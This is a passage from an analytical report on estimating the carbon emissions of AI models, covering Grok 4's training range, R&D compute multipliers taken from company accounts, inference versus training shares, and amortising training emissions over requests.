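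| PUE | 1.2 | General assumption | 1.10, reported for GPT-3 | −8% |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg per kWh | Natural gas | 0.33 kg per kWh, Tennessee's grid average | −33% |

The choice between Epoch AI's power inputs and Olmo 3's has little effect on the result, because the differences between individual inputs nearly cancel. Epoch AI's values give 1,279 watts per chip for the whole data centre, and the Olmo 3 values give 1,355, which is 6 per cent more.

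The estimate of 246 million GPU-hours is harder to defend. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require each chip to average 565 trillion FLOP per second, or 57 per cent of the H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Olmo 3 achieved 41 to 43 per cent. xAI may have trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak speed. If it did not, the GPU-hours are probably too low or the FLOP too high. Both figures rest largely on the same vague company statements, so comparing them cannot show which is wrong.

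The carbon intensity depends on how xAI powered its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI writes that mobile gas turbines appear to have been the main power source during Grok 4's training. Any grid electricity would bring the average below 0.49, while inefficient turbines could raise it. Masley calculates that the same run would have emitted about 115,000 tonnes on the average US grid and 62,000 on California's.

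Stanford's estimate for Grok 4, 72,816 tonnes, differs from Epoch AI's by a factor of two. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* attributes the difference to the gas turbines. But gas is only about 1.3 times as carbon-intensive as the US grid average, so if Stanford used that average, a factor of 1.6 remains unexplained.

#### How wide the range should be

Epoch AI gives no range for Grok 4's energy, but it does give ranges for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which it estimated from the training cluster. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and the training time at 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

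Multiplying the two low values gives 86 million GPU-hours, and multiplying the two high values gives 396 million. That range is too wide, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent and log-normal (equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor), the 10th and 90th percentiles of the product are about 107 and 320 million, a factor of 1.7 on either side of 185 million. At the power per chip that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, GPT-4.5 would have used roughly 140 to 410 GWh.

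Grok 4's GPU-hours are probably at least this uncertain, since they depend on an assumed increase over an earlier model.

### Estimating research computing from company accounts

A final run's cost does not show how much was spent on the experiments before it. Denain and Wu studied two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed on the Hong Kong stock market in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, including their spending on computing for research and development. Most of the companies' models are also public, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs separately, by converting each model's training FLOP to GPU-hours and multiplying by a price per GPU-hour.

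They took the chips' peak speed to be 989 trillion FLOP per second, the 16-bit rating of NVIDIA's H800, except for one model that MiniMax trained in 8-bit arithmetic. They assumed 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They also assigned a range to the number of FLOP when a developer had disclosed too little to determine it.

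Denain and Wu then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picked a random value for each uncertain input and calculated the total cost, repeating this 50,000 times to produce a median and a spread. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for every model, because they regard these as conditions of the market or period. Errors in different models therefore do not cancel out, whereas they would if the program drew separate values for each model.

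Companies pay to develop a model before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to models released a quarter later. They took OpenAI's figures from Epoch AI's earlier work.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Models released | April 2024 to March 2025 | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
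| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| R&D multiplier, in money | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

#### The error bars

MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million (90 per cent interval: $5 million to $51 million). They defend this large share of the company's training budget by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent (90 per cent interval: 6.4 to 23.5). The 12.2 per cent is a lower bound, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

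That interval corresponds to a multiplier of 4 to 16. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from utilisation and price, which together make the final-run cost uncertain by a factor of about two either way. The same two ranges would put Z.ai's share at roughly 6 to 25 per cent. The differences between the three companies are therefore well within the uncertainty.

Denain and Wu's main text gives the utilisation for reinforcement learning as 5 to 20 per cent, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. Under the lower range, the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much, which would raise the final-run share for any company that used a lot of it.

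The spending totals are uncertain too. OpenAI's figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. If the company had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final-run share 8 per cent.

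Z.ai's total covers fees to outside computing services but not the equipment it owns, so its actual share is probably somewhat lower than 12.3 per cent. MiniMax's share may also be lower, because a separate Epoch AI breakdown puts the company's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for four quarters.

#### Later prospectuses

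Denain and Wu hoped that more listings would supply more data. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

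These totals combine research with serving customers, so they cannot replace the R&D figure in Denain and Wu's method. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports, and Epoch AI treats this as R&D compute. Calculating a final-run share would also require FLOP estimates for Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to early December 2026 cover Anthropic's spending growth but do not include a new final-run share.

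### From spending to carbon

Multiplying the emissions of an OpenAI model's final run by 10.4 gives a correct result only if development emitted as much carbon per dollar as final training, and if the year's research should be attributed to the models released.

#### Price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu apply one price range to all final runs, but a large company buys computing at many prices. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic uses Amazon and Google chips as well as NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. If developers run experiments on older, cheaper chips, a dollar of development buys more GPU-hours than a dollar of final training, so the money multiplier is too low. Idle reserved chips have the opposite effect, because the company pays for them without using them.

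As companies take on their own data centres, their accounts will become a poorer guide to how much computing they use. Since about September 2026, Anthropic has been signing five-year leases for such sites, with payments of $125.2 billion excluding interest. It will owe that rent no matter how much it uses the chips.

OpenAI's total computing capacity provides a rough check on the price per H100-hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this capacity grew during 2024 from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power). Steady growth between those values would have supplied 1.9 to 2.1 billion H100-hours over the year. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on computing, including $5 billion on R&D. That share suggests R&D used 1.4 to 1.6 billion of the hours, at $3.20 to $3.60 each.

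That is more than the $1.50 to $3.00 assumed for the final runs. Those runs cost an estimated total of about $480 million, which buys 226 million GPU-hours at a mid-range price of $2.12 an hour. If the year's total was 1.4 to 1.6 billion hours, the final runs' share rises from 9.6 per cent to between 14 and 16 per cent, and the multiplier falls from 10.4 to between 6 and 7. The prices would match only if OpenAI had nearly all of the year's new chips in place by January.

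#### Energy per GPU-hour

Development generally performs less computation per GPU-hour than final training runs do. Denain and Wu attribute this to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, and warn that their shares measure spending rather than FLOP. A multiplier based on FLOP would therefore be lower than one based on spending.

The effect on energy is smaller, because chips and their servers still draw power while waiting. In the Olmo 3 project, this effect lowered the multiplier only slightly. If OpenAI's development used 25 per cent less energy per hour than its final runs, a multiplier of 10.4 would fall to about 8.

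OpenAI's disclosed power capacity provides another estimate, one that doesn't depend on chip prices. Capacity rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024. If it grew steadily, average draw was 75 per cent of capacity and the R&D share was the same, research and training would have used 1.8 to 1.9 TWh in 2024. Using Epoch AI's figure for power per chip, the final runs' 226 million GPU-hours used about 290 GWh, so the energy multiplier is again between 6 and 7. This assumes that the disclosed capacity covers whole data centres. If it covers only computing equipment, the multiplier is about 20 per cent higher.

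#### The electricity supply

A final run usually needs one very large site, or a few connected ones, while a company can run experiments wherever it has spare chips. The two may therefore use electricity of different carbon intensity. For a project with an energy multiplier of 5, the emissions multiplier would be 4.0 if the final run used gas power at 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour and the experiments used the US average of 0.37. If the two power sources were swapped, it would be 6.3.

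Using the national average for both does not change the multiplier but probably slightly understates the tonnage. Ostrovsky puts the nonrenewable share of data centres' electricity at roughly 65 per cent in 2026, compared with 57 per cent for the whole US grid.

#### The year of spending

The delay between paying for research and releasing a model matters most when spending grows quickly. If the real delay is longer than the one quarter assumed, the relevant spending came earlier, when budgets were smaller, and the published multipliers are too high. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. At that growth rate, each extra quarter of delay would lower the relevant spending, and the multiplier, by about 14 per cent.

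Z.ai's figure is even more sensitive. Epoch AI's breakdown puts $183 million of the company's spending in the first half of 2025, which is 85 per cent of the $216 million that Denain and Wu count for the year to June.

A longer window would not solve this completely, because part of a growing company's research serves later models. If a company trains unreleased models for paying customers, the final runs of those models count as development, which also raises the multiplier. Denain and Wu expect this effect to be small, because such models are probably minor adaptations of released ones.

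### Applying an open project's multiplier to a closed company

If a developer has published neither logs nor research spending, an estimator who wants the project total has to use a multiplier from other developers. The main argument for doing so is that logs and accounts give overlapping ranges. The multipliers are 1.3 to 6.5 in GPU-hours for conventional language models with published logs, and 4.4 to 10.4 in money for the three companies.

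Open and closed developers also have the same reason to experiment, because a mistake in the design of a long pretraining run is expensive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls experiments essential before a large run, because developers need to know the algorithm is right before they commit the money.

OpenAI's figures can be used to test Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6. Multiplying OpenAI's 226 million final-run GPU-hours by 5.6 predicts 1.27 billion GPU-hours of R&D in 2024, 8 to 20 per cent below the range that its capacity suggests. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the multiplier, because the final-run hours are uncertain by a factor of at least 1.7 in either direction, and any multiplier from about 4 to 11 would have been consistent with the capacity estimate.

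The first reason not to borrow a multiplier is that the recommended value has changed quickly. Masley cites an older Epoch AI range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, and applies the median to Stanford's final-run estimate for GPT-4 to get about 11,400 tonnes. Applied to the same estimate, Olmo 3's emissions multiplier of 5.3 would give 27,500 tonnes, and OpenAI's money multiplier for 2024 would give 54,000.

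Even one company's multiplier can change a great deal within a year. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D spending had nearly doubled. If OpenAI's final runs had cost as much in total in 2025 as in 2024, their share of R&D spending would have fallen to about 5 per cent, raising the multiplier to nearly 19.

Multipliers from conventional language models may also not apply to novel systems, since Moshi's was much higher. A company may also divide its research among chatbots, video generators and reasoning models. The multiplier for its whole budget is then a poor guide to any single product, whereas the Olmo 3 accounts cover one family of models.

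Denain and Wu discuss whether imitation lowers a company's multiplier. A company behind the frontier can skip many failed experiments by reading published work, training on the output of leading models or simply learning that a method works. Its multiplier should therefore be lower than a leader's, and applying it to a leader would underestimate the leader's total. MiniMax fits this pattern. Its multiplier is the lowest of the three, and Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its multiplier is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three cases with wide error bars cannot settle the question.

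Open projects differ in ways that could offset this effect. They can learn from published research, but they may also run extra ablations for their own papers, as Kyutai did with Moshi.

AI agents now add to development compute in a way that older logs probably capture little of. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a September 2026 analysis, estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of its R&D compute during one week in July. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Unless agents replace other experiments or make them more efficient, multipliers from 2024 and 2025 will be too low for newer models.

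Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate their compute. If companies published the share of each released model's compute that went to its final training run, estimators would no longer need most of the multipliers they borrow from other projects. The figure would have to cover the whole project, because the share in any one week depends on whether a final run is under way.

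For a conventional language model, a borrowed multiplier is useful as a range of roughly 3 to 10. No one outside the company knows enough to justify a single value within that range.

### A range for Grok 4's development

Grok 4 shows how much of this uncertainty carries through to the tonnage. The calculation needs three ranges, each treated as running from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

- The final run used 179 to 537 GWh. This is Epoch AI's 310 GWh with the factor of 1.7 from the GPT-4.5 estimate.
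- The energy multiplier is 2.7 to 10.4. The low value comes from BLOOM's logs and the high value from OpenAI's spending, and the middle of the range (the geometric mean) is 5.3, the same as Olmo 3's.
- The carbon intensity is 0.33 to 0.51 kg per kilowatt-hour, from Tennessee's grid average to the projected average for the state's AI data centres with on-site gas.

Multiplying the low values gives about 160,000 tonnes, and multiplying the high ones gives 2.9 million. If the three inputs are independent and log-normal, the range narrows to about 280,000 to 1.7 million tonnes, with a median of 680,000. The multiplier accounts for more than half of the remaining uncertainty, and the carbon intensity adds very little.

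The size of xAI's cluster makes the top of that range unlikely. According to Masley, xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Running them all for a year would supply 1.75 billion GPU-hours, only 7.1 times the 246 million in the final run. At Epoch AI's power per chip and the highest carbon intensity, that would emit about 1.1 million tonnes. This limit is high because it assumes that every chip was available all year and none served users, but development that lasted more than a year or used other clusters could exceed it. Epoch AI's estimate that xAI used 615,000 H100-equivalents would triple the limit, but that count is for December 2025, five months after Grok 4 came out.

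A reasonable estimate for Grok 4's development and final training is therefore 280,000 to 1.1 million tonnes, excluding hardware manufacture and use after release. The lower half of the range may be more likely, because Transformer reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements found in rival models. That would fit a company that spent relatively little on experiments and more on the final run.

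## Retraining and use after release

The range for Grok 4 stops at the model's release, but a production system goes on causing emissions for as long as its owner runs it. The owner answers users' requests, retrains the model on new data, corrects faults and keeps spare servers switched on for the busiest hours. Over any period, the total is roughly:

emissions = development + first training run + (retrainings × emissions per retraining) + (requests × emissions per request)

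Emissions per request have to include spare capacity, which can change them greatly. In 2025 Morrison and colleagues simulated a live service by sending the same 2,400 prompts at different rates to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a single H100. When all the prompts arrived at once, the chip processed them in large batches and used about 0.014 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt. At one prompt per second it used 0.16 Wh, nearly 12 times as much. Both figures leave out the energy used to keep the model in memory and listen for requests, so a real service would use more, especially at night.

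### Facebook's production models

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed account of the gap between research and production. It described six models that together used most of Meta's inference computing. One translated text, and the other five ranked or recommended content. The study predates ChatGPT, so its figures are not a guide to the size of current systems, but it still shows how a production footprint builds up.

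Individual production jobs were larger than research jobs, but not enormously so:

| | Median job | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | 1.5 GPU-days | 24 GPU-days |
| Production training | 2.96 GPU-days | 125 GPU-days |

The median production job was twice the size of the median research job, and the 99th-percentile production job was about five times the size of the 99th-percentile research job. A few research runs, on models with a trillion parameters, took more than 500 GPU-days, which made them larger than nearly all production jobs.

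Repetition made a much larger difference than job size. Meta retrained its translation models every week and the models behind its search service every hour. A median production job repeated weekly would take 154 GPU-days in a year, about 100 times the median research job. Repeated hourly, it would take about 25,900 GPU-days, the equivalent of 71 GPUs running all year. Hourly jobs may well be smaller than the median, but an estimate based on one run would still miss almost all of their energy use.

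Meta's six models also had training footprints far larger than that of a single job. They averaged about 173 tonnes, 1.8 times Meena's footprint and about 370 times that of one unusually large job. Such a job, at 125 GPU-days, would emit only about half a tonne, assuming GPT-3's 330 watts per chip, Meta's PUE of 1.1 and the US average carbon intensity. The six models probably needed bigger jobs than most, but their totals also include experiments and repeated training.

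Some retraining is continuous. In what Wu and colleagues call online training, a recommendation model keeps adjusting its parameters to recent data while it is in use, because its data go out of date quickly. Natural-language data go out of date more slowly, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which such data lost half their predictive value in a little under seven years.

Production models also need a supply of data, which training figures usually leave out. For one recommendation model, RM1, the energy divided as follows:

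- 31 per cent went to storing and processing data.
- 29 per cent went to experiments and training.
- 40 per cent went to inference.

A figure that covered all of RM1's training and experiments would still have missed 71 per cent of its energy.

Meta allocated 10 per cent of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure to experimentation, 20 per cent to training and 70 per cent to inference. Capacity is the power that equipment could draw, so it includes servers waiting for the evening peak. In quiet hours, Meta's software released up to 25 per cent of the servers that handle web traffic for other uses, including offline training. If a company shares machines in this way, an estimator has to assign each idle hour to either serving or training so that it isn't counted twice.

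### The claim that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent

Articles on AI's footprint often state that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent of its energy. One influential source is the 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues, who wrote that most companies use more energy to serve a model than to train it. As examples, they cited an NVIDIA estimate that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of the machine-learning "workload" and an Amazon Web Services claim that it made up 90 per cent of "demand" in the cloud.

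Both numbers describe cost and come from product launches in 2019. In March AWS announced servers with an NVIDIA inference chip. AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019) reported from NVIDIA's conference that inference accounted for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the cost of machine learning at scale. In December AWS launched servers with its own inference chip. Its announcement, *Amazon EC2 Update*, cites customers as saying that inference "can account for up to 90%" of their machine-learning costs. AWS still uses a similar figure on a product page, but for infrastructure spending.

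Both companies were selling inference hardware, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of inference. The customers' figure was also a maximum, but others who repeated these statements dropped the words "up to". They also changed a share of cost into a share of workload, and then into a share of energy.

Patterson and colleagues reported in 2022 that about three-fifths of Google's measured machine-learning energy use went to inference and two-fifths to training. The measurements covered everything from research to production, including data-centre overheads, during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The true inference share may have been slightly lower, because their method counted some unrelated processor work as inference.

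Whether serving takes 60 or 90 per cent of the energy can reverse a choice between two models. In 2021 the same team considered a model that takes twice as much energy to train but 20 per cent less to serve. If training takes 10 per cent of the energy and serving 90, that model lowers the total by 8 per cent. At Google's measured split of 40 per cent for training and 60 for serving, it raises the total by 28 per cent.

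In the available figures for companies that mainly develop models, inference accounts for well below half of spending. Epoch AI compiled the figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table shows them alongside the other splits.

| Company and period | What the split measures | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud customers, 2019 | Cost of machine learning | up to 90% |
| Meta, all AI infrastructure | Power capacity | 70% |
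| Meta, translation model | Operational emissions | 65% |
| Google, 2019 to 2021 | Energy | about 60% |
| Meta, RM1 | Energy, leaving out data processing | 58% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Compute spending ($4.1 billion R&D, $2.7 billion inference) | 40% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Compute spending (about $5 billion R&D, $2 billion inference) | under 30% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Compute spending ($142 million R&D, $38 million inference) | 21% |
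| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Compute spending ($183 million R&D, $9 million inference) | 5% |

Anthropic's figures are the least certain of the four. The Information, a technology news site, reported projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent. Epoch AI treated the remaining 60 per cent, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. If Anthropic's cost of sales included anything else, such as customer support, its inference share was below 40 per cent. The computing totals reported from the company's October 2026 prospectus do not show inference separately.

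#### Why the shares differ

Shares of workload, power capacity or spending can differ from shares of energy. Workload can mean the number of operations, which vary widely in the energy they need. At Google, machine learning accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of all floating-point operations but 10 to 15 per cent of the energy, largely because specialised chips do far more arithmetic per unit of electricity than ordinary processors.

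An activity's share of capacity overstates its share of energy use if its machines are often idle. Inference accounted for 70 per cent of Meta's capacity, but it would have used 54 per cent of the energy if its equipment had averaged half power while the training and experimentation equipment ran at full power.

Spending mostly reflects the price of chips. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, so a company could spend the same amount on two activities that use very different amounts of electricity.

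The type of company matters at least as much as the unit. A retailer that downloads a finished model for its app spends almost nothing on training, while Z.ai was spending 20 times as much on research computing as on inference. AWS's customers in 2019 were probably closer to the retailer. The split can also change quickly. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, which increased OpenAI's inference. But the company's research spending also rose steeply.

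None of the energy or emissions splits in the table reaches 80 per cent. A mature product with heavy traffic could exceed that, but an estimator needs the product's own figures to show that it does.

### Spreading training over requests

Amortisation divides a model's training emissions among the requests it answers. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (July 2026), set out the method and its difficulties. All of them work for Amazon, which sells computing for both training and inference. The basic formulas are simple:

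training emissions per request = T ÷ N

f = T ÷ (T + N × c)

- T is the total emissions from training the model.
- N is the number of requests it answers over its whole life.
- c is the emissions from answering one request.
- f is training's share of the emissions from training and use combined.

The share can also be calculated from energy use, with T and c in watt-hours, if training and serving use electricity of the same carbon intensity.

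#### A value for c

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message. This figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it is too high for c, which covers only answering. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's 2025 publication on Gemini as evidence that energy per query has fallen below 1 Wh. A reasonable value of c for a short text exchange is 0.4 Wh.

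In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group published CLEER, a set of energy estimates for closed models. In these estimates, energy use for the same task varied between models by a factor of more than 30. With the same model, a typical session with an AI agent used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, so a figure based on chat is much too low for longer work.

For its *CLEER Dashboard*, Sustainable AI Group ran more than 2,400 tests on open models and matched each closed model to the open ones that performed most like it. For Gemini, it relied on Google's own disclosure, so CLEER does not independently confirm Google's figure. According to the dashboard, the results already include host servers, idle capacity and cooling, and the carbon figures also include hardware manufacture. Applying those overheads again to a value of c taken from CLEER would count them twice.

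#### A worked example

Suppose that a training run uses 45,000 MWh, that each request takes 0.4 Wh, and that the model stays in service for 18 months, or 548 days. At 100 million requests a day:

- 100 million requests × 548 days = 54.8 billion requests
- 54.8 billion requests × 0.4 Wh ≈ 21,900 MWh for serving
- 45,000 MWh ÷ (45,000 + 21,900) MWh ≈ 67 per cent for training

The table repeats this for other volumes and also lists the shares that Bashir and colleagues calculated for a training run of about the same size. Their narrow boundary covers the final training run, to which the wide boundary adds research and development.

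| Requests per day | Energy for serving | Training energy per request | Training share | Amazon team, narrow | Amazon team, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,200 MWh | 8.2 Wh | 95% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 million | 21,900 MWh | 0.82 Wh | 67% | 63% | 89% |
| 2.5 billion | 548,000 MWh | 0.033 Wh | 8% | 6% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 2.2 million MWh | 0.008 Wh | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Serving has used as much energy as training after 112.5 billion requests, or about 205 million a day over the 18 months. Below that volume, an estimate that leaves out training misses most of the footprint. Well above it, an accurate figure for energy per request matters more.

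Bashir and colleagues do not state the energy per request or the lifetime behind their table. Their narrow shares fit about 0.35 Wh over 25 months and 0.67 Wh over 13 months equally well, because only the product of energy per request and lifetime affects the result. Their wide shares imply a training total about five times the narrow one. That is similar to the range they report for BLOOM, from the chips' dynamic energy in the final run to the whole project including hardware.

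The 2.5 billion row corresponds to a very large service such as ChatGPT, for which OpenAI reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to Raza and colleagues. But ChatGPT runs several models and replaces them over time, so a single model may not answer that many requests throughout its life. Dividing one model's training emissions by the whole service's traffic would understate the training share.

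Training's share of the total also depends on the size of the final run. At 2.5 billion requests a day, a 45,000 MWh run would make up 8 per cent of the total, while a run of 310,000 MWh, the estimate for Grok 4, would make up 36 per cent. Agent use lowers training's share. If each of 100 million daily requests were an agent session using 27 times the energy, the share for the 45,000 MWh run would fall from 67 per cent to 7.

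The value of c can also change during a model's life, usually downwards. Meta's engineers cut the energy for serving their translation model by a factor of more than 800 compared with initially running it on CPUs. Caching results shared by many requests cut it by a factor of 6.7, moving to GPUs by a factor of 10.1, and lower-precision arithmetic and better software by a factor of 12. Few services can still improve that much, but an estimate that applies the energy per request at launch to the model's whole lifetime will often overstate the energy for serving.

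### Requests, tokens and chip time

The functional unit is the unit of work to which a footprint is assigned. The example above uses a request, which companies already count for billing and can easily forecast. However, energy use varies widely between requests. Bashir and colleagues cite a sixfold range within one model, from a one-token classification to a 4,000-token conversation, and a more than 25-fold range across types of task.

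Allocating an equal share of training emissions to every request shifts emissions from heavy users to light ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests are short and the other 10 each take six times as much computing. The long requests account for 40 per cent of the computing but receive only 10 per cent of the training emissions. Each short request receives 50 per cent more than it would if emissions were allocated by computing.

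Tokens are a finer measure for language models, and companies already record them. But they do not work for comparing text with images or sound, and they can be misleading for reasoning models, because a short passage of reasoning may take more computing than a much longer plain answer.

Chip time, or device-seconds, follows resource use most closely and applies to any kind of model. In the 2025 OLMo 2 tests, the 13-billion-parameter model would have to answer between 1.9 and 22.1 billion requests, depending on how fast they arrived, before its inference emissions equalled those from its training. These counts correspond to 60 and 46 years of chip time on one H100, respectively. The request counts differ twelvefold but the chip times differ by only about 30 per cent, because a busy chip draws similar power whether it handles one request or many.

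Device-seconds have practical drawbacks. Not every company can measure the chip time of each request, and users have no intuitive sense of the unit. Forecasting in device-seconds also requires predicting both how many requests will arrive and how much chip time each will need.

Companies could instead divide emissions by revenue or by completed tasks. Bashir and colleagues reject value-based units for public reporting because higher profits alone would make a model look cleaner. They recommend tokens for text-only services, with a compute-based unit alongside for comparison, and device-seconds for services that combine text, images and sound.

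Under the life-cycle assessment standard ISO 14044, two models can be compared only if they perform the same function to the same quality. If a small model uses half as much energy per request as a large one but needs three attempts to produce a usable answer instead of one, it uses 50 per cent more energy for the same result.

### How long a model stays in service

The number of lifetime requests depends on events that have not happened when training ends. A model does not wear out. Its owner retires it when something better appears, often because a competitor has released a new model. Bashir and colleagues list these periods from release to retirement or replacement:

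- Claude 2: about 13 months
- Llama 2: about 14 months
- GPT-3.5 Turbo: about 16 months
- GPT-4: about 25 months

Llama 3 had been in use for at least 13 months and was still available. The end date is less clear for Llama than for the other models, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it after its successor appears. All five models came out in 2023 or 2024, so the range may not fit newer ones.

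In the worked example at 100 million requests a day, the training share is 74 per cent over a lifetime of 13 months and 60 per cent over 25 months. Doubling the lifetime changes the share less here than a tenfold change in traffic, and traffic is just as hard to predict as lifetime. Bashir and colleagues cite a 55 per cent rise in ChatGPT's traffic after the release of GPT-4o. If traffic were that much higher over a model's whole life, its training emissions per request would be 35 per cent lower.

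They suggest starting with a cautious estimate, updating it every quarter or year, and settling the final figure when the model retires. The last step keeps training emissions from going uncounted. Suppose a company expects 25 months of service at 100 million requests a day and assigns 0.59 Wh of training energy to each request. If it retires the model after 13 months, it has assigned only about 23,400 of the 45,000 MWh used in training. Spreading the remaining 21,600 MWh over the requests already answered raises the figure to 1.14 Wh per request.

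Updates after release make the end of training hard to define. Developers continue to fine-tune many production models, train them on users' feedback or refresh their data. Analysts can count an update as a new model, or add its emissions to the original total and spread them over future requests. No standard specifies which method to use, and the choice can change the published figures considerably.

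For example, suppose that the developer updates the model in the worked example halfway through its 18 months, that the update uses 4,500 MWh, and that requests stay at 100 million a day. If the update counts as a new model, and all the original training is assigned to the first nine months, the result is 1.64 Wh per request before the update and 0.16 Wh after it. If the original training is spread over all 18 months and the update is added over the last nine, the result is 0.82 Wh before and 0.99 Wh after. The service and the electricity use are the same in both cases, but energy per request appears to fall by 90 per cent with the first method and rise by 20 per cent with the second.

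These choices affect only product figures, such as the emissions from one request, and not a company's annual inventory.

### Many companies using one model

When several companies build products on one model, each must decide whether to count the emissions from training it. Meta reported about 2,290 tonnes for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 together. If a thousand companies each added the full amount to their product's footprint, their reports would total 2.29 million tonnes. None of the footprints would include training emissions if every company assumed that Meta had already counted them.

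The usual methods for dividing a shared footprint do not work well here. Dividing by use requires the total number of requests, which nobody can observe for an open model. Dividing by revenue requires figures that companies keep private. Bashir and colleagues list three alternatives, none of which has become a convention:

- Only the original developer reports the base model's training, and other companies report their own fine-tuning and inference.
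- The developer publishes an amount to add for each download or each request.
- Each company declares what fraction it has included and how it chose it.

Counting the base model's training emissions only in its developer's footprint is the simplest way to avoid duplication, but it makes products built on other companies' models look cleaner than products built from scratch. Dividing the emissions by request is fairer, and it is practical for a developer that serves the model itself, since it can count every request. Dividing them by download is much cruder, because one copy might answer a billion requests and another none. Declared fractions of the emissions are easy to publish, but nobody can check that they add up to the total.

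Companies that fine-tune an open model also cause new emissions, which few of them report. Raza and colleagues argue that the combined computing for all such derivatives can exceed that of the original training. Their example does not support this for Llama 3, which took 7.7 million GPU-hours to train. They count 146 documented derivatives, each taking between 1 and 500 GPU-hours. Even at 500 each, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, about 1 per cent of the original training. Matching the original would take about 15,400 derivatives of that size. The true number of derivatives is unknown and probably well above 146, since Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, datasets and applications. However, most derivatives are likely to be near the low end of the GPU-hour range.

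## How developers and researchers report training energy

Developers who report training energy usually do so in the model card, a short document that accompanies a released model. It typically gives the type of chip, the GPU-hours, the power per chip and the total emissions in tonnes. Some researchers run software that reads the chips' power during training, or enter the details into an online calculator afterwards. A few organisations carry out a full life-cycle study. Laws and published standards are recent, so most of these practices are informal, and the figures often cover different things.

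### Model cards

Meta has published training footprints for several generations of its Llama models. For Llama 4, a family of mixture-of-experts models from 2025, Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces the entry from Meta's card:

| | GPU-hours | Power per GPU | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 700 W | 1,354 t | 0 t |
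| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 700 W | 645 t | 0 t |
| Total | 7.38 million | – | 1,999 t | 0 t |

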